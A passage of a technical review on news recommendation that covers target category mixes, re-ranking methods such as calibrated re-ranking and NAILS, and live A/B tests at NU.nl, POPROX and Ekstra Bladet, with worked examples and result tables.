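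Neither article of the Act sets a category mix. An option without profiling could list the newest stories, so that the mix depends on what was published recently, or the most popular ones, so that it depends on what other people clicked. The Act defines platforms as services that distribute content supplied by their users, so a newspaper that recommends only its own stories is probably not covered by either article.

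*What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) notes that some news organisations hold licences that require them to support a public interest defined in law. These organisations may find it hard to justify a target based only on readers' histories.

### One newsroom and one reader

Suppose a newsroom publishes 200 articles a day: 48 on politics, 12 on finance, 70 on sport, 40 on entertainment and 30 on lifestyle. A reader's last 100 clicks include 10 on politics, none on finance, 60 on sport, and 15 each on entertainment and lifestyle. The reader says they want more politics and finance, and less sport. The table gives the target under each standard, in percent. The last column is the share of places in the list that would have to change category to meet the target if the list initially matched the reader's history.

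| Standard | Politics | Finance | Sport | Entertainment | Lifestyle | Hard news | Change from history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's history | 10 | 0 | 60 | 15 | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| Published mix | 24 | 6 | 35 | 20 | 15 | 30 | 25 |
| Equal shares | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| At least 25% hard news | 20 | 5 | 50 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 | 15 |
| Reader's request | 25 | 10 | 40 | 5 | 20 | 35 | 30 |

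Applying the minimum takes two steps. First, the soft categories shrink proportionally from 90% to 75%, so sport gets $60 \times 75/90 = 50\%$. Politics and finance then split the remaining 25% in the ratio in which the newsroom publishes them, four to one. Splitting it according to the reader's history would give all 25% to politics, because the reader has never opened a finance article.

A publisher following the liberal model would choose between the mix in a reader's history and the mix the reader requests, which differ by 30 percentage points for the same person. The mix of published articles suits the participatory model best because it is the same for everyone. Setting a minimum share is a compromise that leaves sport at half of the list.

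Equal shares would be hard to fill from the finance desk's 12 articles. Each would appear about six times as often as each of the 70 sport articles, and a reader who saw three different lists of 20 in a day would get all 12. Small shares are hard to meet in short lists. In a list of ten, 6% finance is 0.6 of an article, so the re-ranker would have to meet the target over several lists, with three finance articles across every five lists.

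## Re-ranking towards a chosen mix

Once a publisher has chosen a target mix, a re-ranker turns the ranker's scores into a list that meets it. The simplest methods have no target and spread the list over more topics. Others measure how far a list is from the target, or change the articles' weights until the wanted categories rise. Every change to the ranker's order lowers the total predicted clicks, because sorting by score already gives the highest total.

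### Adding variety without a target

An interleaving re-ranker groups the candidates by topic, keeps each group in score order, and takes the best remaining article from each topic in turn until the list is full, skipping topics that have run out. In an example from Verachtert and colleagues, the ranked list has ten sport articles, then three on politics, two more on sport and one on the economy. With six places to fill, interleaving gives sport, politics, economy, sport, politics, sport.

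Sorting by score would have given all six places to sport. Interleaving gives sport half of them and moves the economy article, the lowest-scoring of the sixteen candidates, to third place. The economy category's share rises from 6% of the candidates to 17% of the list, a stage ratio of 2.7.

The method pushes every list towards equal shares, whatever the reader's interests. NU.nl has six topics, so a list of five never repeats a topic as long as at least five topics have articles. The reader's history determines only the order, the article that represents each topic, and which topic is left out. Verachtert and colleagues found that the topics in fourth to sixth place were often irrelevant to the reader, and that the second article from a topic was often very similar to the first. Taking the 25 sub-sections in turn wouldn't have helped, because a topic with many sub-sections could then dominate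 the list, which the editors refused to accept.

Maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which comes from document search, lets the scores count for more. It builds the list one article at a time, and each time picks the article $i$ with the highest value of

$$\lambda \, s(i) - (1-\lambda) \max_{j \in L} \text{sim}(i, j)$$

where $s(i)$ is the article's score, $L$ is the list so far, and $\lambda$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.7 and similarity is 1 within a category and 0 otherwise. A sport article with a score of 0.90 comes first. A second sport article scoring 0.85 is now worth $0.7 \times 0.85 - 0.3 = 0.295$, while a politics article scoring only 0.60 is worth 0.42 and takes second place.

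MMR's penalty depends on the most similar article already in the list, so if similarity is measured by category labels, the penalty for another sport article is the same after one sport article as after five. Once every category has appeared, MMR goes back to picking by score, and the rest of the list can be all sport. Comparing the articles' text avoids this, because a third report on the same match is then penalised more than an interview with a swimmer.

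NU.nl's other method works in the opposite direction, by removing articles. It starts with the ten best-scoring articles, adds up each one's similarity to all the others, deletes the one with the highest total, and repeats this until five are left. Suppose the ten are six sport articles, two on politics, one on the economy and one on culture, and similarity again means sharing a category. Each sport article starts with a total of 5, each politics article with 1, and the other two with 0. The method deletes four sport articles first. Sport and politics then have two articles each and tie for the last deletion, so sport ends up with one or two of the five places.

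NU.nl compares the articles' text, so mistakes in the topic labels don't affect the selection. The remaining articles keep the ranker's order, so the reader's closest matches usually come before the more unusual articles. But the method ignores scores once it has its ten articles, so it can drop the reader's best match. If all ten are about sport, it returns five different sport articles.

None of these methods is designed to produce a particular mix. Steck points out that if there are only two categories, the most varied list is half and half, even for someone whose history is 70% one and 30% the other. A designer could tune $\lambda$ until this person's list was split 70 to 30, but the right value may differ for another person.

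### Trading score against distance from the target

Steck's calibrated re-ranking puts the target into the formula. It looks for the list $L$ that maximises

$$(1-\lambda) \sum_{i \in L} s(i) \; - \; \lambda \, D_{KL}(P \,\|\, \tilde{Q})$$

where $P$ is the target distribution and $\tilde{Q}$ is the list's own category mix with 1% of the target blended in. The first term rewards a high total score, the second penalises distance from the target, and $\lambda$ sets how much score the publisher will give up to get closer.

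The reader from the earlier example clicks on sport with probability 0.07 and on politics with probability 0.03, and there are ten candidate articles in each category. The target is now 70% sport and 30% politics. The table shows the best list of ten for every value of $\lambda$.

| $\lambda$ | Sport | Politics | Expected clicks | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.04 | 10 | 0 | 0.70 | 1.13 |
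| 0.04 to 0.25 | 9 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| 0.25 to 0.59 | 8 | 2 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Above 0.59 | 7 | 3 | 0.58 | 0 |

The first politics article removes most of the divergence, and each further one reduces clicks by the same 0.04 for a smaller improvement. The thresholds also depend on the scale of the scores, so a value of $\lambda$ from one system doesn't have the same effect in another that uses a different scale. If the ranker expressed the same probabilities as percentages (7 and 3), the last threshold would be 0.993 instead of 0.59.

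Steck builds the list greedily, repeatedly adding the article that raises the formula's value most. With $\lambda$ at 0.7, sport takes first place, because a list with only sport diverges less from the target (1.13) than a list with only politics (2.86). A politics article in second place then cuts the divergence to 0.08. The next three articles are sport, and the other two politics articles come sixth and tenth. Someone who looks at only the first four articles therefore sees one on politics.

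KL divergence changes by different amounts when a category has one article too many and when it has one too few. In a list of ten with this target, two politics articles give a divergence of 0.028 and four give 0.021, although both are one article off. KL divergence is also more sensitive to errors in small categories. Showing a category 1% of the time instead of 2% counts as a larger error than showing another 49% of the time instead of 50%. Steck considers both properties useful because sorting by score tends to crowd out small interests.

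The greedy procedure doesn't always find the best list. Steck proves that it reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value of a closely related function. *Calibrated Recommendations for Users with Decaying Attention* (2023) proves the same bound for a more elaborate algorithm, for items that each have their own blend of genres. The problem is simpler for news when each article has a single label. The best articles to take from a category are always its top scorers, so the re-ranker only has to decide how many to take from each category.

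The target can differ from the reader's own history. Steck suggests blending the history with a second distribution, such as equal shares or the average of all readers, so that categories the reader has never opened can appear. A publisher could use its published mix as the second distribution. For the reader whose history was 10% politics, 60% sport and no finance, an even blend with a published mix of 24% politics, 35% sport and 6% finance would give a target of 17% politics, 47.5% sport and 3% finance.

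A separate penalty may be unnecessary if the publisher changes what the score measures. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* considers a person who wants one genre 70% of the time and another 30%, and who uses only the best item in the list. Items in the wanted genre have values drawn from an exponential distribution, and the rest are worth nothing. The expected value of the best of $k$ items in the wanted genre is proportional to $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/k$. If the genres are sport and politics, the $k$-th sport article therefore adds $0.7/k$ and the $k$-th politics article adds $0.3/k$. Filling ten places with the largest additions gives seven sport and three politics articles, which is the calibrated list. This result depends on the exponential distribution and on the reader opening just one article.

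In *Calibrated Recommendations: Survey and Future Directions*, Da Silva and Jannach (2025) reviewed 53 papers on calibration and found that almost all used film data. They warn that calibration could work badly for news because it may suppress popular or trending stories. If the target mix came only from a reader's history, someone with no interest in politics would get little election coverage on voting day.

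### Reweighting the ranker's probabilities

Kruse and colleagues designed NAILS (Normative Alignment of recommender systems via Internal Label Shift) for publishers who want to steer the mix across the whole site. It needs no search for the best list. If $p(i \mid u)$ is the model's probability that reader $u$ picks article $i$, and the article belongs to category $c$, the new probability is

$$\tilde{p}(i \mid u) \; \propto \; p(i \mid u) \cdot \frac{\tilde{p}(c)}{p(c)}$$

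Here $p(c)$ is the share of probability the model gives the category across all readers, and $\tilde{p}(c)$ is the share the publisher wants. If news is at 10% and the target is 20%, NAILS doubles the weight of every news article. The other categories must fall from 90% to 80% in total, so if they all shrink in proportion, NAILS multiplies their weights by 0.89. It then rescales each reader's probabilities to add up to 100%. A setting between 0 and 1 controls the mix of new and old probabilities.

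The multipliers are the same for everyone, but readers start from different places:

| Reader's probability for news before | After |
|---|---|
| 2% | 4.4% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 50% | 69% |

Readers therefore keep their differences, which helps if the publisher wants to preserve personalisation, but the overall mix can miss the target. Suppose news makes up 2% of recommendations for five readers and 50% for a sixth, an average of 10%, and the target is 20%. NAILS raises the average only to 15%, because rescaling removes much of the increase for the sixth reader. The formula would meet the target exactly if that reader had more weight than the others. Kruse and colleagues weight all readers equally and accept an approximate match.

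### Calibrated re-ranking and NAILS on Ekstra Bladet's articles

Kruse and colleagues compared the two methods on EB-NeRD. NRMS scored the same 155 articles for 200,000 readers, and each method then picked ten articles per reader. One of the two targets, the editorial target, was the category mix of the candidate lists, which Ekstra Bladet's editors curate. The other gave all nine categories equal shares.

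The table shows the lowest average KL divergence per reader that each method reached at any setting. Coverage is the percentage of the 155 articles that appeared in at least one reader's list at that setting.

| Method | KL, editorial target | Coverage | KL, equal shares | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRMS alone, top ten | 3.80 | 88.4 | 4.87 | 88.4 |
| Calibrated re-ranking | 0.50 | 85.2 | 0.03 | 77.4 |
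| NAILS, top ten | 3.42 | 92.3 | 3.16 | 85.8 |
| NAILS, random draw | 2.03 | 100 | 2.51 | 100 |

Calibrated re-ranking came much closer to both targets for individual readers. For equal shares, it did as well as any method could. With nine categories and ten places, the best possible list has two articles from one category and one from each of the others. Its KL divergence is 0.028, the same figure Kruse and colleagues report.

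The editorial target is harder to match in a list of ten articles because it includes several small categories. If a list leaves out categories that make up 10% of the target and matches the rest perfectly, its divergence is still 0.37. Some of the remaining 0.50 is therefore unavoidable. Some probably comes from the greedy procedure, since the divergence rose to 0.57 when $\lambda$ increased from 0.5 to 0.99. An exact search would have got at least as close to the target at 0.99 as at 0.5.

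When NAILS took the top ten articles, it barely changed each reader's divergence from the editorial target. But when Kruse and colleagues combined all the readers' lists, NAILS matched the editorial mix well, and better than calibrated re-ranking did. Both results are possible because differences between readers cancel out in the total. Suppose the target is half sport and half news. If half the readers get ten sport articles and the other half get ten news articles, the total matches the target perfectly, but each reader's list has a divergence of 1.96 (with Steck's 1% blend). NAILS changes how many readers fall into each group. It doubles the weight of news for every reader, but a sport fan's news articles may still rank below the tenth sport article.

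For individual readers, drawing the ten articles at random did more than the reweighting. For the editorial target, the drawn lists were already at 2.06 before NAILS changed any weights, and NAILS reduced that only to 2.03. The reweighting mattered more for equal shares, where it reduced the figure from 3.89 to 2.51.

NAILS has to multiply the weights of small categories by large factors when the target is equal shares. If the model gives a category 1% of the probability, each of its articles gets eleven times its old weight. A moderate setting (0.3) lowered the divergence of the top-ten lists to 3.16, but at 0.99 the divergence was back up to 4.03 and coverage had dropped to 73.5%, probably because the same few articles from small categories now reached the top for almost everyone.

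The right method depends on whether the target applies to the whole site or to each reader. A publisher that wants politics to get a quarter of all exposure can use NAILS, which takes one multiplication per article. If every reader must see some politics, the publisher needs calibrated re-ranking or another method that checks each list.

Kruse and colleagues also measured accuracy on the logged impressions. AUC rose with both methods under the editorial target, slightly more with NAILS, but generally fell under equal shares. They don't explain the rise. NRMS is a weak ranker on this dataset, so adjusting its category shares may have corrected some of its mistakes, and a stronger ranker might not improve at all.

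### Targets for something other than category

Publishers may set targets for article features other than category, such as tone or the political parties mentioned. Several experiments from 2025 show what happens to the category mix when the target doesn't include category.

*D-RDW* (Li, Heitz and colleagues, 2025), short for diversity-driven random walks, combines a simple recommender with strict quotas. The algorithm links each reader to the articles they have clicked, forming a network. It then takes three random steps, from the reader to a clicked article, to someone else who clicked it, and to another article that person clicked. The articles it reaches most often become the strongest candidates. New articles have no clicks, so the algorithm links them to the readers of the three most similar older articles.

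Next, D-RDW chooses the list by integer programming, a method for picking whole items under fixed rules. Each article has a variable $x_i$ that is 1 if it is in the list and 0 if not. For a list of 20 with 15 political articles and 10 positive ones, the problem is

$$\max \sum_i c_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i = 20, \;\; \sum_{i \in \text{political}} x_i = 15, \;\; \sum_{i \in \text{positive}} x_i = 10$$

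where $c_i$ is how likely the walk is to reach the article, or another quantity such as its recency. An editor could write a rule for finance or sport in the same way. These rules are absolute, whereas calibrated re-ranking can trade a worse match for a higher score. If no set of 20 articles obeys the rules, D-RDW looks for 19 with the same proportions, then 18, and so on. It can also take longer walks to find more candidates. It fills any places still empty with random articles.

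Li and colleagues tested D-RDW on a small version of EB-NeRD, drawing lists of 20 articles from more than 4,400. They set targets for tone and party mentions, and deliberately left out categories. They applied the same targets to three neural rankers using greedy KL (a version of Steck's method) and PM-2. PM-2 allocates places in the list much as a proportional electoral system allocates seats, so each place a group gets lowers its priority for the next one.

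D-RDW and greedy KL both met the targets exactly, but this took strong intervention. Articles mentioning both government and opposition parties made up only 0.41% of the supply, around 18 articles, but had a target of 15%, or three places in every list. The category mix changed little by comparison. Intra-list diversity by category was 0.79 for NRMS both before and after greedy KL, and 0.81 for D-RDW.

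Heitz and colleagues ran the same comparison with Informfully Recommenders on three datasets, including NeMig, a collection of German news about migration. The table shows intra-list diversity by category before and after greedy KL. The targets again covered only tone and parties.

| Ranker | EB-NeRD | MIND | NeMig |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTUR | 0.74 → 0.75 | 0.62 → 0.77 | 0.74 → 0.62 |
| NPA | 0.75 → 0.78 | 0.75 → 0.69 | 0.58 → 0.57 |
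| NRMS | 0.79 → 0.79 | 0.76 → 0.81 | 0.71 → 0.68 |

The same re-ranker made LSTUR's lists more varied by category on MIND and less varied on NeMig. On MIND, it increased category variety for two of the three rankers and reduced it for the third. The effect depends on which categories the articles with the required tone and parties belong to, so a publisher that wants to control the category mix has to include categories in the re-ranker's target.

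Informfully also includes a re-ranker that, after each click during a visit, lowers the rank of articles that share attributes with the clicked one. Heitz and colleagues tested it with simulated readers, some of whom mostly clicked at the top of the list. On MIND, the re-ranker cut the category diversity of NPA's lists from 0.75 to 0.44, so diversifying one feature can reduce the diversity of another.

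Neither study shows how much the re-ranking reduced accuracy. Heitz and colleagues chose not to recalculate AUC after re-ranking, and Li and colleagues report it only for the original models. Those AUCs were between 0.549 and 0.565 on EB-NeRD for every model except the random baseline, so none of the models predicted clicks well even before re-ranking.

Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron (2025), in *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations*, diversified by frame, the angle that an article emphasises. Their formula adds a second term to the relevance score:

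$$s(i) = s_{\text{content}}(i) + \lambda \, s_{\text{frame}}(i)$$

Both terms measure similarity to the articles the reader has clicked, one by content and one by frame. A negative $\lambda$ favours articles whose frames differ from those in the reader's history. The table shows the results on EB-NeRD, averaged over five training runs. The last column is the divergence between the categories in the list and those in the reader's history, on a scale from 0 to 100.

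| $\lambda$ | AUC | Divergence from history by category |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.4 | 70.7 |
| −0.1 | 61.0 | 70.8 |
| −0.4 | 59.6 | 74.6 |
| −1.0 | 56.3 | 74.4 |

Changing the frames thus also changed the categories, but going from −0.4 to −1.0 lowered AUC by another three points without changing the categories any further. Frames and categories are moderately associated in this dataset, with a Cramér's V of 0.33 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1. Dattawad and colleagues see this as a drawback, because a reader who wants other angles on the same subject may be steered to another subject.

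Their second dataset, from the Brazilian publisher Globo, is of little use for studying topics because most of its category labels are state names. The frame labels are also unreliable. The classifier was right for 67% of articles in its English test set and 53% in a Portuguese one, and Dattawad and colleagues give no accuracy figure for Danish.

### What the candidates allow

A re-ranker can only use the articles it receives. If the target calls for two finance articles in a list of ten and there is one among the candidates, no method can fill the second place. NAILS can double that article's weight, and calibrated re-ranking can set $\lambda$ to its maximum, but the share of finance stops at 10%. In general, if there are $n_c$ candidates from category $c$ and $N$ places, the category's share of the list can't exceed

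$$\frac{\min(n_c, N)}{N}$$

The size of the candidate set therefore matters a lot for small categories. Finance made up 6.9% of the candidates on MSN News in the 2019 data. If each candidate independently had that chance of being about finance, 85% of sets of ten would contain fewer than two finance articles. The share would fall to 27% with 37 candidates, the average on MSN, and to below 1% with 100.

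Da Silva and Jannach found that calibration studies most often use 100 candidates, although some used 10 or 20 and others 1,000. A smaller set keeps the recommendations relevant, since even its lowest-ranked article has a fairly high score, but it leaves less room to change the mix. NU.nl's choice of five articles from ten candidates is cautious by comparison.

These percentages are optimistic for personalised systems, because the missing articles aren't spread evenly across readers. A football fan may get no finance candidates on any day, while another reader gets twenty. The re-ranker can then do least for the readers whose lists are furthest from the target. Before attributing missed targets to the re-ranker, a publisher can identify and count the lists whose candidates make the target impossible.

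The publisher has to fix this at an earlier stage. It can reserve places for finance articles in retrieval, or widen the search as A2CG does. It can also have the re-ranker retrieve more candidates when it has too few, as D-RDW does with longer walks. At a site with a few hundred eligible articles, the ranker may be able to score them all, leaving only what the newsroom has published as a limit.

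Reiter-Haas and Lex (2025), in *Towards Multi-Aspect Diversification of News Recommendations Using Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe a simple repair in which the re-ranker swaps an article with an over-represented label for a similar one with an under-represented label. This runs into the same limit since, as they note, a suitable substitute may not exist. If the only finance candidate is a dull notice about bond yields, the swap meets the target but gives the reader a poor article.

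For feeds that readers scroll through, Reiter-Haas and Lex propose counting everything shown in a recent window as one list. This would also help with target shares too small to meet in a single list, since the re-ranker can add a finance article whenever finance falls below its target in the window. They present these as ideas for future research and report no experiments.

### Diversifying at several stages

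If a re-ranker receives too few varied candidates, a publisher might do better to diversify at an earlier stage. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Full-stage Diversified Recommendation*, tested this on a short-video platform with over 100 million daily users. They tried three methods, each at two stages, in live experiments that lasted 3 to 13 days.

The first method, exploration, shows people less familiar categories. In retrieval, it counts good and bad reactions to each category and uses the counts to draw categories at random, so that a category with few reactions still has a chance of being drawn. In ranking, it sometimes lowers the weight of a category the person has watched a lot and raises the weight of a new one.

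The second method, which they call debiasing, divides each video's score by the average rate at which users of the whole platform watch videos in that category:

$$s'(i) = \frac{s(i)}{\text{average rate for the category of } i}$$

The method ranks a video highly if the user is much more likely to watch it than people usually are to watch videos in that category. Like NAILS, it corrects for categories that score well with everyone, but it has no target mix.

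The third method looks at every run of ten videos in a list and rewards lists that combine high scores with dissimilar neighbours.

The table gives percentage changes relative to users who had the normal system. Repetition measures how often neighbouring videos share a category, so a negative number means more variety. Range is the number of narrower categories a person saw during the experiment. Coarse ranking is a quick first scoring of thousands of videos, and fine ranking is the slower scoring of the hundreds that remain.

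| Method | Stage | Repetition | Range | Long views | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Retrieval | −1.09 | +1.27 | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| Exploration | Fine ranking | −1.61 | +0.77 | +0.06 | +0.17 |
| Debiasing | Coarse ranking | −0.86 | +2.76 | +0.08 | −1.30 |
| Debiasing | Fine ranking | −3.34 | +3.36 | +0.18 | −0.43 |
| Dissimilar neighbours | Fine ranking | −4.65 | −0.18 | +0.92 | −0.82 |
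| Dissimilar neighbours | Re-ranking | −2.31 | −0.06 | −0.22 | −0.26 |

Fine ranking gave the best results overall. Li and colleagues explain that the earlier stages still contain many videos that don't interest the person, so adding variety there often brings in more of those videos. By the re-ranking stage, only tens of videos are left, and most match the person's main interests. Li and colleagues didn't try debiasing at that stage because their analysis showed that it added almost no categories to lists shorter than 40.

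The method that separates similar neighbours reduced repetition at both stages, but people saw slightly fewer categories over the whole experiment. It seems to have only spread the same categories more evenly through the feed. A news site that measured only the variety within each list could mistake this for a wider selection.

The advantage of fine ranking may be smaller in news. The video platform chose from millions of items, so its re-ranker received only a tiny part of the supply. At a site as small as NU.nl, a re-ranker that received every eligible article could choose from as many articles as the ranker. Li and colleagues also report no confidence intervals, and several of the changes are below 0.1%.

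Publishers can also build the target into the ranker's training. Da Silva and Jannach describe systems that penalise the model during training when its lists differ from a person's usual categories. One of them reverses the usual order. Its ranker is trained for calibration, and a re-ranker then moves the best matches to the top to restore relevance. Training for the target avoids some computation when a reader opens the page, but the publisher has to retrain the model to change the target. With calibrated re-ranking or NAILS, an editor can change it without retraining, for example on the morning of an election.

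## Testing on real readers

Publishers can use logged data to see how a re-ranker changes a list, but not whether readers would open the articles it adds, because readers could click only on what the site displayed at the time. A method that does better on logs can also do worse on the live site. Kruse and colleagues compared NRMS with ZoRRO, a simple formula that scores articles by their age and their similarity to what the reader has clicked. ZoRRO was more accurate on Ekstra Bladet's logs, with an AUC of 63.8% against 62.5%, but NRMS had the higher click-through rate when both ran on the live site. Publishers therefore run A/B tests, in which different groups of readers get different versions of the site at the same time.

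### What a live test needs

The publisher has to assign readers to the groups at random and, ideally, keep each reader in the same group throughout. Comparing this month's readers with last month's would confuse the effect of the recommender with the effect of changes in the news. At NU.nl, Verachtert and colleagues found that click-through rates varied more over time than between the methods they tested.

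The site also has to log the category of every article it shows and every article readers open. If sport's share of clicks falls, the publisher can then tell whether readers saw less sport or ignored more of it. The log should cover the whole page, because a recommender can gain clicks by taking them from other articles on the page. Holzleitner and colleagues describe a 2010 test at Google News in which a new method raised the click-through rate of the recommended articles by 30%, but not that of the homepage as a whole.

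Finally, the test has to be long and large enough. It should cover whole weeks, since the supply of sport changes at weekends, and preferably several of them, so that one big story doesn't decide the result. A common rule of thumb for the number of impressions needed in each group is

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

where $p$ is the click-through rate and $\delta$ is the difference to be detected. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The rates on Ekstra Bladet were 4.19% for ZoRRO and 4.33% for NRMS. Detecting a gap that small takes about 330,000 impressions per group, and more in practice because one reader's clicks aren't independent of each other.

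### Three re-rankers at NU.nl

For two weeks in January 2025, Verachtert and colleagues randomly divided NU.nl's users into four equal groups, all with the same personalised ranker. One group got its lists unchanged, and another got lists interleaving the site's six topics. For the other two groups, the re-ranker removed the most similar articles, measuring similarity with embeddings from the language model BERT in one group and with word frequencies in the other. The test covered two lists of five on the homepage and a page of 20 in the app.

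| Method | CTR (%) | Usual number of topics in top five | Lists with that number (%) | Intra-list similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No diversification | 11.61 | 2 | 40 | 0.17 |
| Topic interleaving | 10.74 | 5 | 70 | 0.16 |
| Removal by embeddings | 11.91 | 3 | 50 | 0.11 |
| Removal by word frequencies | 11.62 | 2 | 40 | 0.13 |

Removal by embeddings had the highest click-through rate and interleaving the lowest. Interleaving more than doubled the usual number of topics but barely reduced the similarity of the articles' text. Verachtert and colleagues point out that the general, sport and culture sections can all carry articles about the same celebrity.

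The click-through rates are useful for comparing the four groups but not for comparing NU.nl with other sites. Verachtert and colleagues don't define an impression, and their traffic figures imply much lower rates than the ones they report. The main homepage list, for example, gets about 180,000 clicks a day from 3 million impressions, a rate of 6%.

All three methods moved recommendations away from the dominant topics. Without diversification, sport and general news dominated the main homepage list, and very little of it was about the economy. Diversification reduced sport, mostly by showing less football, the largest sport sub-section. Within general news, the two removal methods gave more exposure to world, domestic and economic news and less to the other sub-sections.

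When similar articles were removed using embeddings, general news made up a smaller share of recommendations than before but a larger share of clicks. Verachtert and colleagues suggest that removing similar sport articles let general news appear higher in sport fans' lists. Interleaving and removal by word frequencies recommended about the same proportion of sport articles, but sport's share of clicks differed substantially between them, probably because interleaving recommended sport to everyone, while removal by word frequencies recommended it mainly to people who read it.

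### Why interleaving cost clicks

Interleaving used almost every topic that had articles, so a reader who follows only football and politics would get three of the five articles from other topics. The topics are also broad and uneven, so whether two articles share a topic label doesn't reliably show how similar they are.

The methods also chose from different sets of articles. On the homepage, the removal methods chose only from a reader's ten best-scoring articles, while interleaving could go as far down the ranking as necessary to find another topic. The test therefore doesn't show whether the lost clicks came from using topic labels or from going too far down the ranking. Interleaving might have lost fewer clicks if it had been limited to the ten best-scoring articles, or if it had aimed for three topics, the number that removal by embeddings usually produced.

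The size of the loss depends on the calculation. From the average rates in the table, interleaving lowered clicks by

$$\frac{10.74 - 11.61}{11.61} \approx -7.5\%$$

but Verachtert and colleagues report a fall of 5.84%. They compared the groups hour by hour, to remove the effect of the time of day, and an average of hourly percentage changes can differ from the change in the averages. Suppose the rate falls from 16% to 14.4% in one hour and stays at 4% in another. The hourly changes are −10% and 0%, an average of −5%. The average rate, however, falls from 10% to 9.2%, a change of −8%. The gap at NU.nl suggests that interleaving did most harm in the hours when readers clicked most.

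Removal by embeddings raised clicks by 2.6% under the first calculation. Verachtert and colleagues report that its advantage over the other methods was statistically significant. But their test treats each hour as a separate observation, even though many of the same people visit in different hours, so their intervals are probably too narrow.

### Readers noticed relevance but not variety

In March 2025, Verachtert and colleagues asked users of the app's personalised page to rate its 20 articles from 1 to 5. Everyone got removal by embeddings in the first week and no diversification in the second. About 11,000 people saw the questions each week; 182 answered in the first and 184 in the second.

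| Statement | No diversification | Removal by embeddings | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The articles are relevant to me | 3.38 | 3.69 | 0.002 |
| The articles provide a rich variety | 3.67 | 3.48 | 0.059 |

Readers rated the diversified lists as more relevant but not more varied. The variety score was slightly lower, though chance could explain the difference. Verachtert and colleagues suggest that articles with different wording can seem alike to readers if they share a broad topic, and that a change of topic is easier to notice. If so, interleaving might have scored better on variety, but the survey didn't include it.

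This evidence is weaker than the click data because the two groups answered in different weeks. Verachtert and colleagues found no major news events in that period, but the articles still differed. Fewer than 2% of the people who saw the questions answered them, and those who did may not be typical.

### Balancing domestic and world news

In *Balancing Domestic and Global Perspectives*, Sun, Zent and colleagues (2026) tested a re-ranker with a target mix, which NU.nl's re-rankers lacked. They used POPROX, a research platform that emails a daily selection of Associated Press (AP) articles to volunteers in the United States. The test ran from 18 May to 22 June 2025 with 120 readers, randomly assigned to three groups of 40.

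All three groups had NRMS as the ranker and a version of Steck's calibrated re-ranking. In the first group, the re-ranker matched only the topic mix of each reader's past clicks. In the second, it also matched the split between domestic and world news in what AP published that day. For this group, it built a list of ten by repeatedly adding the article that gave the highest value of

$$0.15 \cdot \text{score} - 0.25 \cdot D_{\text{topic}} - 0.60 \cdot D_{\text{location}}$$

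where each $D$ is a KL divergence from the target. The first group's formula left out the last term. The third group had the same re-ranker as the second, and GPT-4o-mini also rewrote some headlines to connect articles with the reader's interests.

The topic targets thus followed the reader's history, while the location targets followed the publisher's output. The distinction between domestic and world news also overlaps with topic, because "U.S. news" and "World news" are two of POPROX's 14 topic labels.

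The re-ranker brought exposure and consumption much closer to AP's mix. The table shows the estimated divergence from that mix in the first group and the reductions in the other two.

| | Divergence, topic only | Reduction, topic and location | Reduction, with rewritten headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.06 | 97% | 92% |
| Consumption | 0.10 | 93% | 92% |

These percentages look dramatic partly because the divergence was small to begin with. If AP's mix were half domestic and half world news, a divergence of 0.06 would mean a newsletter split 67:33. A 97% reduction would bring the split to about 53:47. For consumption, the split would go from about 71:29 to 56:44.

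The change in consumption shows that readers didn't cancel out the new mix by ignoring the added articles. It isn't evidence that they became more interested in world news, since they could click only on what the newsletter contained. Readers who clicked at random would have shown the same change.

Sun and colleagues calculated divergence using all the articles a reader had received or opened up to that point, so the measure doesn't show whether each newsletter was balanced. A cumulative mix also fluctuates less as articles add up, which may be one reason the first group's divergence fell over the five weeks without any location target.

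The location target's effect on clicks is uncertain. A typical reader in the first group had a 4% chance of clicking on a recommended article. Adding the target multiplied the odds of a click by an estimated 1.5, but the difference wasn't statistically significant ($p = 0.36$). Only 67 of the 120 readers clicked on anything, and the analysis left out the rest. Sun and colleagues found no evidence that the target reduced clicks, but a test this small could easily miss a moderate loss or gain.

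The third group's rewritten headlines made no significant difference to the mix of articles that people opened. If an article resembled one the reader had already opened, the language model wrote a headline that mentioned the connection. For example, the headline for a report on Google's antitrust trial in the United States referred to the company's earlier setback in Europe. Otherwise, the headline referred to the reader's favourite topics.

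Headlines of the first kind raised the odds of a click by about 42%, but only 10% of the articles had such a headline. The result is less certain than one from a randomised comparison, because the software chose these articles for their similarity to something the reader had opened. The model accounted for readers' interest in the topic, but not in that particular story.

Such headlines can also distort the news. In a pilot, the model compared an article about the death of Virginia Giuffre with one about a change of leadership at 7-Eleven, presenting both as stories of "determination". Sun and colleagues then raised the similarity required for this kind of headline.

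The results may not carry over to news sites. POPROX's readers were research volunteers, and its ranker was trained on MSN News clicks. In *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn’t) Teach Us*, Higley, Burke and colleagues suspect that this ranker favours some topics and represents a reader's separate interests poorly. A re-ranker may therefore have more to correct on POPROX than on a site that trains its ranker on data from its own readers.

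### Similar clicks from different mixes

A publisher can also change the category mix by choosing another ranker. In the 2024 experiment at Ekstra Bladet, NRMS and ZoRRO each served 45% of readers, and the other 10% got the most popular articles. All three methods chose from the same 250 candidates. The table shows each category's percentage share of the top five, and the last column shows clicks divided by impressions.

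| | News | Sport | Entertainment | Crime | CTR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23.7 | 44.2 | 15.7 | 7.2 | – |
| NRMS | 21.3 | 41.1 | 19.3 | 8.2 | 4.33 |
| ZoRRO | 47.2 | 27.1 | 23.5 | 1.6 | 4.19 |
| Most popular | 47.7 | 12.0 | 22.1 | 6.1 | 2.96 |

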